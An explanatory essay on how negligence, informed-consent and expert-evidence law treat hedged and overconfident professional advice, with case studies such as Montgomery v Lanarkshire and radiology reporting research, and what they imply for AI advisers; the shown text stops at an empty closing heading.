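# How professional liability law treats hedging and overconfidence, and what it implies for AI advisers

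## What the law asks of an adviser who is not sure

Professional liability law determines when doctors, lawyers, accountants and other experts must pay for harm caused by their careless work or bad advice. Most of it is tort law, the rules for suing someone over a wrongful injury. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed most of it case by case, as they did in England.

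Much professional advice concerns things the adviser cannot know for certain, such as whether a lump is malignant or whether a tax authority will accept a deduction. An adviser can lead a client into a bad decision by sounding surer than the evidence allows, or leave the client with nothing to act on by qualifying everything. People now take medical, legal and financial questions to AI advisers, meaning AI systems that give the kind of advice a licensed professional would give, and these systems show the same two faults.

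### Negligence in four steps

Most claims against professionals are for negligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four things the claimant (in American usage, the plaintiff) has to prove: the defendant owed the claimant a duty, the defendant breached it, the breach caused an injury, and the injury is of a kind the law compensates. The claimant must show that each is more likely true than not.

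An adviser's duty depends on their relationship with the person. Under *Medical Malpractice* (2025), the model instruction for Massachusetts juries, someone who mentions symptoms to a doctor at a neighborhood gathering does not become that doctor's patient. But a person does become a radiologist's patient when the radiologist interprets their x-ray, even if the two never meet or speak. A telephone or video appointment can also create the relationship.

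Breach means falling below the standard of care, the conduct expected of a reasonably competent member of the profession. Massachusetts jurors compare the defendant with the average qualified doctor in the same specialty at the time of the treatment. Expert witnesses tell them what that doctor would have done, and jurors are not allowed to look it up themselves.

Negligence counts as a cause only if the same harm would not have happened without it. It need not be the only cause or even the main one. A complaint about overconfidence can fail this test. If a doctor wrongly said "certainly benign" but the patient would have refused the biopsy anyway, the patient has no claim for the delay.

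Courts readily recognize bodily injury and property damage as losses. They are warier of claims for purely financial loss, which is the usual kind when tax, legal or investment advice goes wrong. Claimants in those fields often sue instead for negligent misstatement, a related tort that covers a careless false statement on which another person reasonably relied.

### Why a wrong answer is not by itself a breach

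Under the four steps, an error alone does not make an adviser liable. Berz (2026) writes in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that English law imposes liability for failing to make a reasonable choice, not for making a wrong one. Massachusetts judges tell jurors that a bad outcome, "standing alone, is not evidence of negligence", and that doctors may use their judgment within a range of options as long as the whole range meets the standard of care.

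The leading English case, *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), shows how far this protects a defendant. A patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or manual restraint. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions, and the hospital won because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what its staff had done. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added, or in its own view clarified, that such an opinion must have a logical basis. The child in that case died without being intubated, but the defendant won because the court accepted expert evidence that not intubating was a reasonable judgment.

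An adviser who is unsure may have to find out more. Under the Massachusetts instruction, doctors "cannot predict everything accurately", but they must meet the standard of care in deciding whether to investigate further by asking, testing or other means. To decide how much is required, English courts weigh the size of the risk and the gravity of the harm against the burden of precautions and the social value of the activity. A 2% chance of a fatal bleed may therefore call for a scan even though a 30% chance of a mild rash calls for nothing. Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999) to show that a small likelihood of serious harm can make a failure to refer the patient indefensible. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), by contrast, the court did not impose liability for a risk that nobody in the field knew of at the time.

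An adviser who was unsure and turned out to be wrong can therefore avoid liability if they handled the doubt competently. That includes what they told the client about it. English doctors, for example, have a specific obligation to explain to patients that a diagnosis or outcome is uncertain.

### Three bodies of law, three questions

Stated confidence matters in other areas of law besides malpractice. Suppose a pathologist examines a mole and thinks it about 80% likely to be harmless. In a malpractice claim, the court judges the pathologist's competence by asking whether a colleague of ordinary skill would have read the slide the same way or ordered another stain first. Under a duty to warn, the court asks whether the patient heard about the remaining 20% in time to act on it. If the pathologist later testifies as an expert, the judge must decide whether "this mole was harmless" is a reliable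 enough conclusion for a jury to hear. A pathologist who examined the mole competently could still have warned the patient too late or be claiming too much in court.

A duty to warn is a legal obligation to tell someone of a danger. James (2020), in *Elements of a Negligence Claim*, an outline for Oregon legislators, says businesses have a duty to warn customers of latent dangers, meaning those a customer could not be expected to spot. California's courts treat the duty to warn separately from ordinary competence. Justia's *Series 500*, the state's list of medical negligence instructions, has one instruction on the standard of care, another on the duty to warn a patient, and a third on a psychotherapist's duty to protect the intended victim of a patient's threat, even though the victim was never the therapist's patient. Unlike a diagnosis, a warning has to come before anyone knows whether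 the danger is real, so an adviser who waits to be certain will warn too late.

Under testimony rules, the penalty for overclaiming is exclusion from the trial rather than damages. In American federal courts, the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) requires the side that calls an expert to show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. That side need not show that the expert is right. The rule's drafters adopted an appeals court's statement that "the evidentiary requirement of reliability is lower than the merits standard of correctness."

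In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave trial judges factors for assessing reliability, including whether anyone has tested the technique and its known or potential error rate. Four years later, in *General Electric v. Joiner*, it allowed judges to reject an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. The drafters amended the rule in 2023 to stress that each opinion must stay within what the expert's method can reliably support. Of the three bodies of law, this one comes closest to regulating confidence itself, because a trial judge can exclude an opinion for being overstated even when a malpractice court would excuse it for doing no harm.

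The same committee has considered extending the test to machine output. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a draft Rule 707, which would require AI output offered without an expert to meet the same reliability requirements as an expert's opinion. The worry was that a party could otherwise avoid Rule 702 by having a technician run the system and print the answer. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft and held it for further study, so it is not law.

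### Hedges, disclaimers and calibration

A hedge is wording that makes a particular statement less certain, such as "probably" or "cannot exclude". A disclaimer is a general notice attached to all of an adviser's output, such as "AI can make mistakes", and it is the same whether the answer is an established fact or a guess. Overconfidence is stating more certainty than the evidence or the speaker's record supports.

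Calibration is the match between how confident a speaker claims to be and how often the speaker is right. If a well-calibrated adviser gives 100 answers and says "90% sure" each time, about 90 of them are right. If only 70 are right, the adviser is overconfident by 20 percentage points. An adviser who says "70% sure" and is right 90 times in 100 hedges too much. Researchers have several formulas for summarizing these gaps in a single score.

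Calibration can only be judged over many answers. An adviser who was 90% sure and turned out wrong may be perfectly calibrated, since one in ten such answers should be wrong. The law similarly holds that a bad outcome does not prove negligence. Overconfidence is also hard to prove in an ordinary lawsuit, because the suit concerns one answer and most of the evidence lies in the adviser's other answers. A judge applying *Daubert* can ask for the error rate of an expert's method, while a malpractice jury hears mostly about one patient.

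### Four things an AI adviser could disclose

Proposals to make AI advisers "transparent about uncertainty" can mean quite different things. The table separates four of them, with invented examples.

| Disclosure | Example | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| That the adviser is an AI | "You are chatting with an automated assistant." | What kind of thing is answering |
| A general disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." | That errors happen |
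| System-level error rates | "In testing, this tool missed 6% of fractures." | How often the tool errs overall |
| Answer-level confidence | "Probably a sprain, about 60% sure. I cannot exclude a fracture." | How far to trust this answer |

Only the last of the four disclosures changes from one answer to the next, so an AI adviser could make the other three in full and still state a guess as a fact.

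The difference between the last two is easy to underrate because both involve percentages. Of the earlier 100 answers, 70 of them right, 60 might have been to common questions and 40 to rare ones, with the adviser getting 57 of the common ones and 13 of the rare ones right. "Right 70% of the time" would be a true system-level disclosure, but it would fit neither group, because the adviser is right 95% of the time on common questions and about a third of the time on rare ones. Putting "70% sure" on every answer would even count as good calibration over the whole hundred, but a user with a rare question would still trust the answer far too much.

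Berz draws a similar distinction for hospitals, between the information a doctor needs before adopting a tool and the information that must accompany each output so that the doctor can interpret it. Berz argues that a good overall record does not by itself oblige a doctor to follow the machine, partly because an average can hide systematic harm to a minority of patients. This distinction does not exactly match the one used here, because an explanation of why a system flagged a scan helps a doctor interpret the output but may not indicate how sure the system is.

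Rule 702 concerns both system-level information and individual opinions. According to the committee notes in the U.S. Code, a judge weighing forensic testimony should, where possible, receive an error rate for the method, and must also keep each opinion within what the method supports.

### Whom a claimant can sue

A person or an organization has to answer for the absence of any disclosure the law might require, because software cannot. Under English law, an AI has no legal personality and can owe no duties, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce confirmed in July 2026, as reported in SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The possible defendants are the professional who used the software, the business that deployed it and the company that developed it.

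The most familiar defendant is the professional who uses the AI. A doctor who acts on an AI's suggestion is still treating the patient and must meet the standard of care. The doctor's employer may be liable too, since employers are generally liable for torts that employees commit in the course of their work. That doctrine does not easily extend to the AI itself. AI systems, as Berz puts it, "are not employees"; they are proprietary products that distant companies design and control.

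Users often deal directly with a business's chatbot, with no professional in between. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a customer who booked flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had told the customer to apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page the chatbot linked to ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada argued it was not liable for what the chatbot told people. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", called it "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

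The sum is small and the ruling binds no other court, but the reasoning is useful. The duty came from the ordinary relationship between a company and its customer, so the claimant did not have to show that the chatbot was acting as a professional. The claimant did have to show reasonable reliance, and the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. A hedge could have changed the result by making reliance less reasonable. The passage the tribunal quoted contained no hedge, and a customer has much less reason to rely on "You can probably apply afterwards, but confirm this before booking" than on a flat instruction with a deadline. It is less clear whether a disclaimer at the foot of the page would have had the same effect.

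Developers have a less direct relationship with the user. A claimant can allege that they designed or tested the system carelessly, or can try a product liability claim, under which a commercial seller is liable for injuries from a defective product even if it took every care. The second claim doesn't require proof of negligence, but the software must count as a product and false certainty in its answers must count as a defect, and neither is obvious.

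California's Assembly Bill 316 bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts says the law took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability and blame one another. For example, a hospital can say that the developer never revealed how often the tool fails, and the developer can reply that the hospital used it on the wrong patients.

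The outcome will then depend largely on who holds the records. The developer usually has the error rates and internal confidence scores, and the patient does not. Berz argues that courts may draw inferences against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information within its control. The Civil Resolution Tribunal did something similar when it accepted a customer's figure for a bereavement fare because Air Canada had produced no evidence of what the fare would have been.

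## Montgomery v Lanarkshire: telling a patient about an uncertain risk

A doctor can estimate a risk correctly and still be liable for not mentioning it. The leading British authority on informed consent is Kerr and Reed's UK Supreme Court judgment in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Under that judgment, a patient's consent does not protect a doctor who carelessly left out risks or alternatives the patient needed to know about.

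### The risk the doctor left out

Nadine Montgomery, who was expecting her first baby in 1999, had insulin-dependent diabetes and was just over five feet tall. Diabetic mothers tend to have large babies with broad shoulders, and they have a 9–10% chance of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's head comes out but the shoulders stick in the mother's pelvis. Staff can usually free the baby. Lords Kerr and Reed put the chance of a nerve injury to the baby's arm at about 0.2%, and the chance of oxygen loss leading to cerebral palsy or death at less than 0.1%.

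Montgomery's obstetrician, Dina McLellan, told her that the baby was larger than usual but did not mention dystocia. McLellan testified that if she mentioned it, "most women will actually say, 'I'd rather have a caesarean section'", and she thought a caesarean was not in their interests. Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, but she had not asked about specific risks. McLellan said she would have explained them if Montgomery had asked.

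McLellan also ignored the margin of error in her estimate of the baby's weight, because allowing for it would mean "sectioning virtually all diabetics". She would have offered Montgomery a caesarean for a baby over 4 kilograms, and from a scan at 36 weeks she predicted 3.9. She knew that such estimates can be wrong by 10% either way, which here meant anything from about 3.5 to 4.3 kilograms. She had also calculated the weight for a date five days before the planned delivery. For the planned date, the estimate would have been over 4 kilograms.

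The baby weighed 4.25 kilograms. His shoulders stuck, and it took 12 minutes to deliver him. The loss of oxygen caused cerebral palsy affecting all four limbs, and a nerve injury paralyzed one arm. A planned caesarean would have prevented these injuries.

### From the profession's test to the patient's

The Scottish courts rejected the claim. They applied *Bolam*, as qualified by *Bolitho*, and two experts called by the health board thought McLellan's advice had been acceptable.

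In *Sidaway* (1985), the House of Lords had largely extended *Bolam* to warnings, but with two qualifications. A doctor had to answer a patient's specific questions truthfully, and a judge could still find that a risk was so obviously important that any prudent doctor would disclose it. The Scottish judges thought neither qualification helped Montgomery, because she had expressed a worry without asking a question and grave injury was very unlikely.

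Kerr and Reed held that *Bolam* was the wrong test for what a doctor must tell a patient about risks. Doctors learn from their training how likely a complication is, but not how much it should matter to a patient. Two doctors who agree on all the medicine may tell patients different amounts because they disagree about how much say patients should have, and neither would be liable under *Bolam*. The rule that made disclosure depend on a patient's questions was worse, because patients who know the least about the risks are also the least able to ask about them.

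Under the test they adopted, a doctor must take reasonable care to ensure that the patient knows about any material risks in the recommended treatment and any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if "a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance" to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The second part comes from the Australian case *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), about a patient, already blind in one eye, whose operation carried a risk of blindness in the other.

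A doctor does not have to tell a patient who does not want to know, or delay urgent treatment of someone who is unconscious. A doctor may also withhold a risk if disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health. That exception does not allow a doctor to stay silent to stop a patient from making a choice the doctor dislikes, as McLellan did. McLellan also testified that Montgomery would "no doubt" have asked for a caesarean if she had known of the risk, which settled causation.

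The courts disagreed partly because they considered different risks. The Scottish judges looked at the chance of grave injury to the baby, which was well under 1%. Kerr and Reed looked at the chance of dystocia, which is an emergency in its own right and dangerous for the mother, who has a hemorrhage after the birth in 11% of cases. McLellan could truthfully have told Montgomery that the risk was one in 500 or one in ten, depending on which event she meant, and the two figures would have sounded very different.

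Kerr and Reed acknowledged the objections that consultations are short and that doctors might practice defensively, and they accepted a third, that lawsuits would become harder to predict. They suggested, without offering evidence, that patients who understand that treatment is uncertain may be less inclined to sue. According to *Bolam, Bolitho and Informed Consent* (Ruck Keene, 2023), English law on informed consent is the same as Scottish law.

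### No percentage marks the line

An American federal appeals court had reached much the same position four decades earlier. The claimant in Robinson's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) was a 19-year-old FBI clerk whose surgeon recommended a spinal operation for back pain. The surgeon did not tell him that about 1% of such operations led to paralysis. When the patient's mother asked whether the operation was serious, the surgeon replied "not anymore than any other operation". The day after surgery the patient fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralyzed from the waist down. Like McLellan, the surgeon had not mentioned the risk because he feared that doing so would deter patients from treatment they needed.

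Most American courts at the time asked what doctors customarily disclosed. Robinson doubted that any real custom existed and thought that, even if one did, it could not define a patient's right to decide. He asked instead what a reasonable person would consider significant if they were in what the doctor "knows or should know to be the patient's position".

He declined to set a numerical threshold, and the earlier decisions he collected show why one would have been hard to find. One court had required disclosure of a 1% chance of hearing loss, while another had found a doctor not liable over a 1.5% chance of losing an eye. Kerr and Reed likewise wrote that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages". It also depends on how bad the harm would be, what the patient hopes to gain and what the alternatives are.

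Robinson differed from the later British judges on causation. He asked what a prudent person would have decided if properly informed, because an injured patient's own answer is a guess made with hindsight. Kerr and Reed asked what Montgomery herself would probably have done. The claimant lost the new trial that Robinson ordered. According to AORN's *Inspiration of Informed Consent Dead at 78*, the jury thought he had undermined his case by agreeing to a second operation after the first had left him partly paralyzed.

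### Survival statistics and the choice of options

Two later cases limited what a doctor has to disclose. In *Arato v. Avedon* (1993), the California Supreme Court considered the case of Miklos Arato, whose surgeon had found pancreatic cancer while removing a kidney. Only 5–10% of people with that cancer lived five years. Arato had ticked a box on a form saying he wished to be told the truth, but his doctors did not give him that figure. They said they had told him that most patients die of the disease, that he was at serious risk of recurrence and that a recurrence would be incurable. His chief oncologist believed such patients "wanted to be told the truth, but did not want a cold shower". In more than 70 visits, neither Arato nor his wife asked how long he had to live.

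Arato died about a year after the operation. His family argued that he would have refused chemotherapy and put his business in order if he had known the odds. A jury found that the doctors had told him enough, and the court upheld the verdict. It kept the patient-based test but refused to require doctors to disclose life expectancy, or any other particular kind of information, in every case. It also held that the doctors' duty did not extend to Arato's business affairs.

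Arabian called survival statistics "inherently unreliable" as a guide to one patient's fate. That is too dismissive, since any forecast for an individual has to start from what happened to similar people. A better argument was that 5–10% was probably too pessimistic for Arato, because his surgeon had caught the tumor unusually early and removed it with a clear margin. But the doctors could have given him the figure and explained why they hoped he would do better. Another weakness in the family's claim was that, months before his death, Arato read a newspaper article with even worse survival rates, showed it to his oncologists, and carried on with the treatment.

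The second limit concerns alternative treatments. In the UK Supreme Court case *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the patient had gone into hospital twice with chest pains. A cardiologist did not prescribe anti-inflammatory drugs, because he was not in pain when she saw him and there was no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He died of a cardiac arrest the day after going home. His family said she should have told him the drugs were an option.

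The court held that *Bolam* still governs which treatments count as reasonable alternatives. Suppose there are ten possible treatments, each with respectable medical support, and a doctor reasonably rules out six. The doctor must then discuss all four that remain, including their risks, and not just the one they prefer. They need not mention the other six, even if they know that other responsible doctors would offer them. The judges feared that requiring doctors to discuss all ten would overwhelm patients with information and encourage defensive medicine.

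*Disappointingly clinical*, a journal article on *McCulloch*, argues that the decision contradicts *Montgomery* and could undo much of its progress. The criticism is strong on uncertainty, because disagreement among competent doctors is some of the best evidence a patient could have that a recommendation is open to doubt, and after *McCulloch* a doctor can leave that disagreement out.

### Numbers, vague warnings and self-doubt

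None of these courts required doctors to state percentages, but a vague warning may not be enough. At the *Montgomery* trial, the health board's lawyer described an imaginary conversation in which the doctor says the baby is "largish" and "there are risks", but recommends trying a vaginal delivery. One of Montgomery's own experts said he could accept that if the doctor then asked whether the mother was happy with the decision. That warning would be hard to defend under the test the Supreme Court adopted, because the mother would still not have heard of dystocia. Like "there are risks", the warning "AI can make mistakes" gives the listener no particular danger to weigh.

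Kerr and Reed also required the information to be comprehensible. A doctor does not fulfil the duty by "bombarding" a patient with technical detail or by "routinely demanding her signature on a consent form". A developer that relies on a long list of warnings in its terms of service would have the same problem.

The courts have said less about a doctor's doubts about their own judgment. Kerr and Reed recorded the 10% margin of error in the weight estimate, but they based their decision on the chance of dystocia and did not say whether McLellan should have disclosed the margin. There is a good argument that the margin was material. The range included the weight at which McLellan would have offered surgery, so by saying "I expect 3.9 kilograms, but it could be 4.3", she would have let Montgomery know that the decision was close.

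A doctor also cannot disclose a risk that nobody could reasonably have known about. In *Duce* (2018), which the UK Supreme Court followed in *McCulloch*, the Court of Appeal held that professional expertise determines which risks the doctor should have known about, and a court then decides which of those the doctor should have told the patient about. Mrs Duce suffered permanent pain after a hysterectomy in 2008, but gynecologists did not yet understand that risk well enough to have a duty to warn of it.

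### Should an AI adviser meet the same test?

The reasoning in these cases applies to more than doctors. Robinson wrote that a physician's duty to disclose follows "the same legal principles applicable to others in comparable situations". Kerr and Reed thought their judgment relevant to other healthcare providers. In both cases the patient depended on the adviser for information and might not have known what to ask. A pregnant woman who asks a chatbot whether she can deliver a large baby normally is in much the same position. If it answers only the literal question, she has to ask about the risks to learn of them, as she would under the rule that Kerr and Reed rejected.

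Informed consent can be relevant to a chatbot's advice even though a chatbot does not treat anyone. The doctrine grew out of the rule that a doctor may not operate without permission, but the law has recognized that people also come to harm by declining care. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), which Arabian discusses, California's highest court held that a doctor's duty included explaining the risks of refusing a routine cervical smear. A chatbot that tells someone they can safely skip a test influences the same kind of decision.

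The objection is stronger when it concerns who owes a legal duty. If a clinician uses the AI, the patient can still sue the hospital trust, which is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective tool, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). A person who consults a chatbot directly would probably have to sue for negligent misstatement and show that they reasonably relied on the answer. The taskforce's draft considered the risk of such claims, according to the law firm CMS's *UKJT consultation*. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law UKJT considers liability for AI harm* adds that a chatbot's reputation for inventing things may matter. Such a reputation makes errors more foreseeable to the business, but it also makes the user's reliance less reasonable.

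Even if the user's reliance was reasonable, negligent misstatement is a poor substitute for *Montgomery* because it covers false statements, and McLellan's fault was failing to mention a risk. Someone in Montgomery's position would have to argue that "you can deliver normally" was misleading without a mention of dystocia. So existing law does not clearly make anyone liable when an AI adviser omits a material risk, though the materiality test is still a good guide to what the adviser should say.

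The other objection is that an AI adviser often lacks the patient's history, so it may not know that the user is diabetic or already blind in one eye. The test partly allows for this, since it covers only what the adviser knows or should know. But Robinson also counted a doctor's "ability to learn" about the patient, and a chatbot can ask questions. If the user does not answer, it can still say which facts would change its advice. Without a medical record, for example, it can say, "If you have diabetes, there is roughly a one in ten chance that the baby's shoulders will get stuck, so ask about a caesarean."

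Missing history is a bigger problem when choosing which options to present. The doctor in the *McCulloch* example may narrow ten treatments to four because they have examined the patient, run tests and made at least a provisional diagnosis. A chatbot that has read three sentences about chest pain has much less basis for ruling anything out. It should either keep more possibilities open or explain that someone needs to examine the user before narrowing the list.

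## A missed brain bleed: hedging, error rates and blame in radiology

Radiologists mostly advise other doctors. They interpret an X-ray or scan and write a report for the referring doctor, who ordered the imaging and decides what to do next. If the report ends with "cannot exclude a tumor", the referring doctor has to work out whether that is a real warning or routine wording.

### What readers make of "cannot exclude"

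Hedges are routine in these reports. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,473 chest X-ray reports with about 14,000 findings, about 2,000 of which were hedged. The most common hedge was "or" (373 times), which joins two possible explanations. "Likely" appeared 239 times and "cannot be excluded" 71 times.

Doctors broadly agree on which phrases express more certainty. Rabaey and colleagues had four language models rank 42 phrases by certainty, then showed six doctors 50 pairs of phrases and asked which of each pair was more certain. The doctors agreed with the ranking 78% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. *Communication in radiology*, a survey at a cancer center, found that radiologists and referring doctors gave "suggestive of" almost the same average score, 7.8 and 7.6. Individual answers varied widely, though,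 so a patient's radiologist and referring doctor may still understand the phrase differently.

Patients, who increasingly read their own reports, can misjudge which phrases express more certainty. AuntMinnie's *For the patient's sake, radiology reports must be clear* describes a survey that researchers offered to 138 patients waiting for scans. According to Diagnostic Imaging, patients thought "probably represents cancer" meant a higher chance of cancer than "diagnostic for cancer" did. They gave "cannot exclude metastatic disease" the lowest score, which corresponded to roughly a 26% to 50% chance.

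Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues (2026), in *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, compared 983 CT reports from a Bangkok hospital with the patients' final diagnoses. Of the 152 patients whose reports used wording such as "cannot be excluded", "possible" or "equivocal", 54 (36%) had appendicitis. Two radiologists reread those 152 reports without looking at the scans and judged that 33 of them meant the appendix was normal. Only one of those 33 patients had appendicitis, compared with 53 of the other 119. Similar wording therefore covered both a 3% and a 45% chance of appendicitis, and a surgeon could only tell which applied by reading the whole report closely.

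Radiologists also misjudge how certain they should be. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) compared 2,662 chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital with reports of CT scans, which show more detail. It used a survey of radiologists to assign a probability to each phrase. When radiologists wrote "possibly", the condition was present more often than the word implies, and when they wrote "likely", it was present less often. They were too cautious about atelectasis, a common collapse of part of the lung, and too sure about infection. The CT reports contain hedges too, so they are an imperfect check, but a better one than the radiologists' own opinion of their X-ray reports.

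The choice of phrase affects treatment. MIT News' *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists' diagnostic reports* gives the example of a doctor who orders a CT scan for "possible" pneumonia but starts antibiotics at once for "likely" pneumonia. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* (Zafar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Rosenkrantz on the wording for a probable cyst. The likelihood of follow-up imaging was 2% after "benign cyst" and 75% after "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded".

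### Guidance on saying "I am not sure"

Professional bodies tell radiologists to commit to a diagnosis where they can. The American College of Radiology (ACR) asks them to give a precise diagnosis "whenever possible" and to recommend further tests when appropriate. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists went further in 2018, saying that every report describing an abnormality should offer a likely diagnosis, even a tentative one.

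McCoubrie (2026), in *The rules of actionable reporting*, uses "hedging" only for vague wording that avoids commitment, and contrasts it with an honest statement of doubt. Nearly every scan leaves some doubt, so McCoubrie advises radiologists to explain it in the report's conclusion, in the words they would use to a colleague, and perhaps to invite the referring doctor to discuss it.

Another approach is to give each term for certainty a set meaning. *How sure are you, doctor?* describes a standard vocabulary that Panicek and Hricak developed in 2009 and print in every report. Slides from the ACR list the values: "consistent with" means more than 90%, "probable" about 75%, "possible" about 50%, "less likely" about 25% and "unlikely" less than 10%. Set meanings help the reader know what the radiologist meant, but they don't make the radiologist any better calibrated.

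Campaigns against hedging can miss this difference. Zafar and colleagues taught radiologists at a Karachi hospital to use more definite language. They counted 82 certainty phrases in 40 reports before the training, 47 in 50 reports a month after the first session, and 57 in 50 after a second. They call this an improvement in diagnostic confidence, but they did not check whether the more confident reports were correct. For edema, a build-up of fluid, Wang and colleagues' method produced the opposite advice, which was to replace many uses of "present" and "likely" with "may".

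### Whether hedging protects the radiologist

Some radiologists write "may represent" about a definite diagnosis because they are afraid of being sued. In Radiology Business' *What happens when radiologists hedge even when certain*, Hoang lists this fear among the reasons, along with inexperience and the belief that imaging is never conclusive.

*Pitfalls of the Vague Radiology Report*, by the radiologist Leonard Berlin (2009), is the best-known argument that hedging fails to protect radiologists from liability. It describes seven patients whose cancers went undiagnosed for months or years after an ambiguous report. One was a 53-year-old man who had a chest X-ray for a new job. The radiologist reported an ill-defined density in the lung that was "probably an artifact, but if indicated, a repeat view is suggested". Nobody repeated the X-ray, and two years later the man had a tumor there. All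 seven patients sued, and every case settled. The four settlements with published amounts ranged from $900,000 to $1.5 million. The man with the lung tumor settled for $1 million, which also covered a codefendant.

Berlin thought most radiologists would consider the seven reports reasonably accurate, but none of them mentioned cancer. Berlin accepts the hedge "carcinoma is possible" because it tells the referring doctor what to worry about, but objects to phrases such as "clinical correlation is recommended", which leave the doctor to work out what the radiologist had in mind. The mother in *Montgomery* would have had the same difficulty with a warning that "there are risks".

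Recommending another test was not always enough either. One report described irritation of the esophagus and recommended another examination by endoscopy or X-ray after treatment. The recommendation was fairly clear, but the report gave no hint of cancer, and the patient did not come back for 14 months. The case settled for $1.25 million.

The referring doctors said they would have acted sooner if the reports had been more strongly worded, but they had an obvious reason to say so because they faced blame for the same delays. Settlements also reflect what lawyers and insurers feared rather than what a court decided. Berlin chose cases in which vague wording ended in a lawsuit, so they don't show how many hedged reports prevented one.

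McCoubrie writes that there is evidence hedging does not protect radiologists, but the article cited, by the radiologist Jonathan Mezrich, mainly offers advice. According to Health Imaging's *5 tips to minimize malpractice risks in radiology*, Mezrich thinks recommending appropriate follow-up can protect a radiologist by "putting the onus back on the referring clinician". That is plausible, and compatible with Berlin's cases if the recommendation also gives the reason for the test.

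Most malpractice claims against radiologists are about how they read the images rather than how they worded the report. *New Study Explores Malpractice Claims Against Radiologists* (American Association for Physician Leadership, 2020) describes a malpractice insurer's analysis of its closed claims, in which misinterpretation of the images was the main factor in 78% of the diagnostic radiology cases. Hedged wording can't help much if the radiologist misses a bleed and reports the scan as normal.

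### False omission and false discovery rates

Hospitals now often give radiologists an AI system that marks scans as suspicious. If a radiologist disagrees with the system and turns out to be wrong, a jury may want to know how reliable the system is. Two error rates are relevant to that question.

The false omission rate is the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong. The false discovery rate is the share of its positive results that are wrong. Suppose an AI examines 1,000 head scans for bleeding, with these invented results:

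| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| AI does not flag the scan | 9 | 891 | 900 |

The false discovery rate is 50 out of 100, or 50%. The false omission rate is 9 out of 900, or 1%. The same calculations work for human readers. In the Bangkok appendicitis study, 4 of 479 negative reports were wrong, a false omission rate of 0.8%, and 17 of 352 positive reports were wrong, a false discovery rate of 4.8%.

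This AI did better than a coin toss despite its 50% false discovery rate. It caught 50 of the 59 bleeds and wrongly flagged only about 5% of the scans without one. Half its alarms were false because bleeds were rare. For the same reason, a low false omission rate can make a tool look better than it is. If only 1% of scans showed a bleed, a program that never flagged anything would also have a false omission rate of 1%.

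### The mock-juror experiment

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how such figures affect blame. They recruited 1,334 US adults aged 18 to 89, according to 2 Minute Medicine. Each read a short scenario about a patient or family suing a radiologist. For 652 people, the scenario involved a missed brain bleed. The other 682 read about a missed cancer, where the patient died after a delay in treatment.

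The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups, which read different things about an AI. They then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and counted a "no" as siding with the plaintiff. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results:

| What participants read | Sided with plaintiff: brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff: cancer |
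|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and its false omission rate is 1% | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and its false discovery rate is 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Even when there was no AI, more than half of the participants blamed the radiologist, which is a high baseline given that a bad outcome does not by itself prove negligence. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* attributes part of the difficulty in such cases to hindsight. Once someone has pointed out an abnormality, even jurors can see it, and they find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist who missed it.

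When an AI found the abnormality that the radiologist missed, findings of liability against the radiologist rose by 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. When the AI missed it too, there was no significant difference.

Disclosing an error rate helped the radiologist in the brain-bleed case. When participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share siding with the plaintiff fell from 73% to 49%, not significantly different from the share in the group with no AI. When participants learned that only 1% of the AI's negative results were wrong, the share fell from 50% to 34%. In the cancer case, the shares also fell, but only by six and seven points, which could easily be chance with about 136 people in each group. The researchers suggested that participants may have reacted differently to the two cases because the illnesses and outcomes differed in severity.

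### Why the error rates lowered the blame

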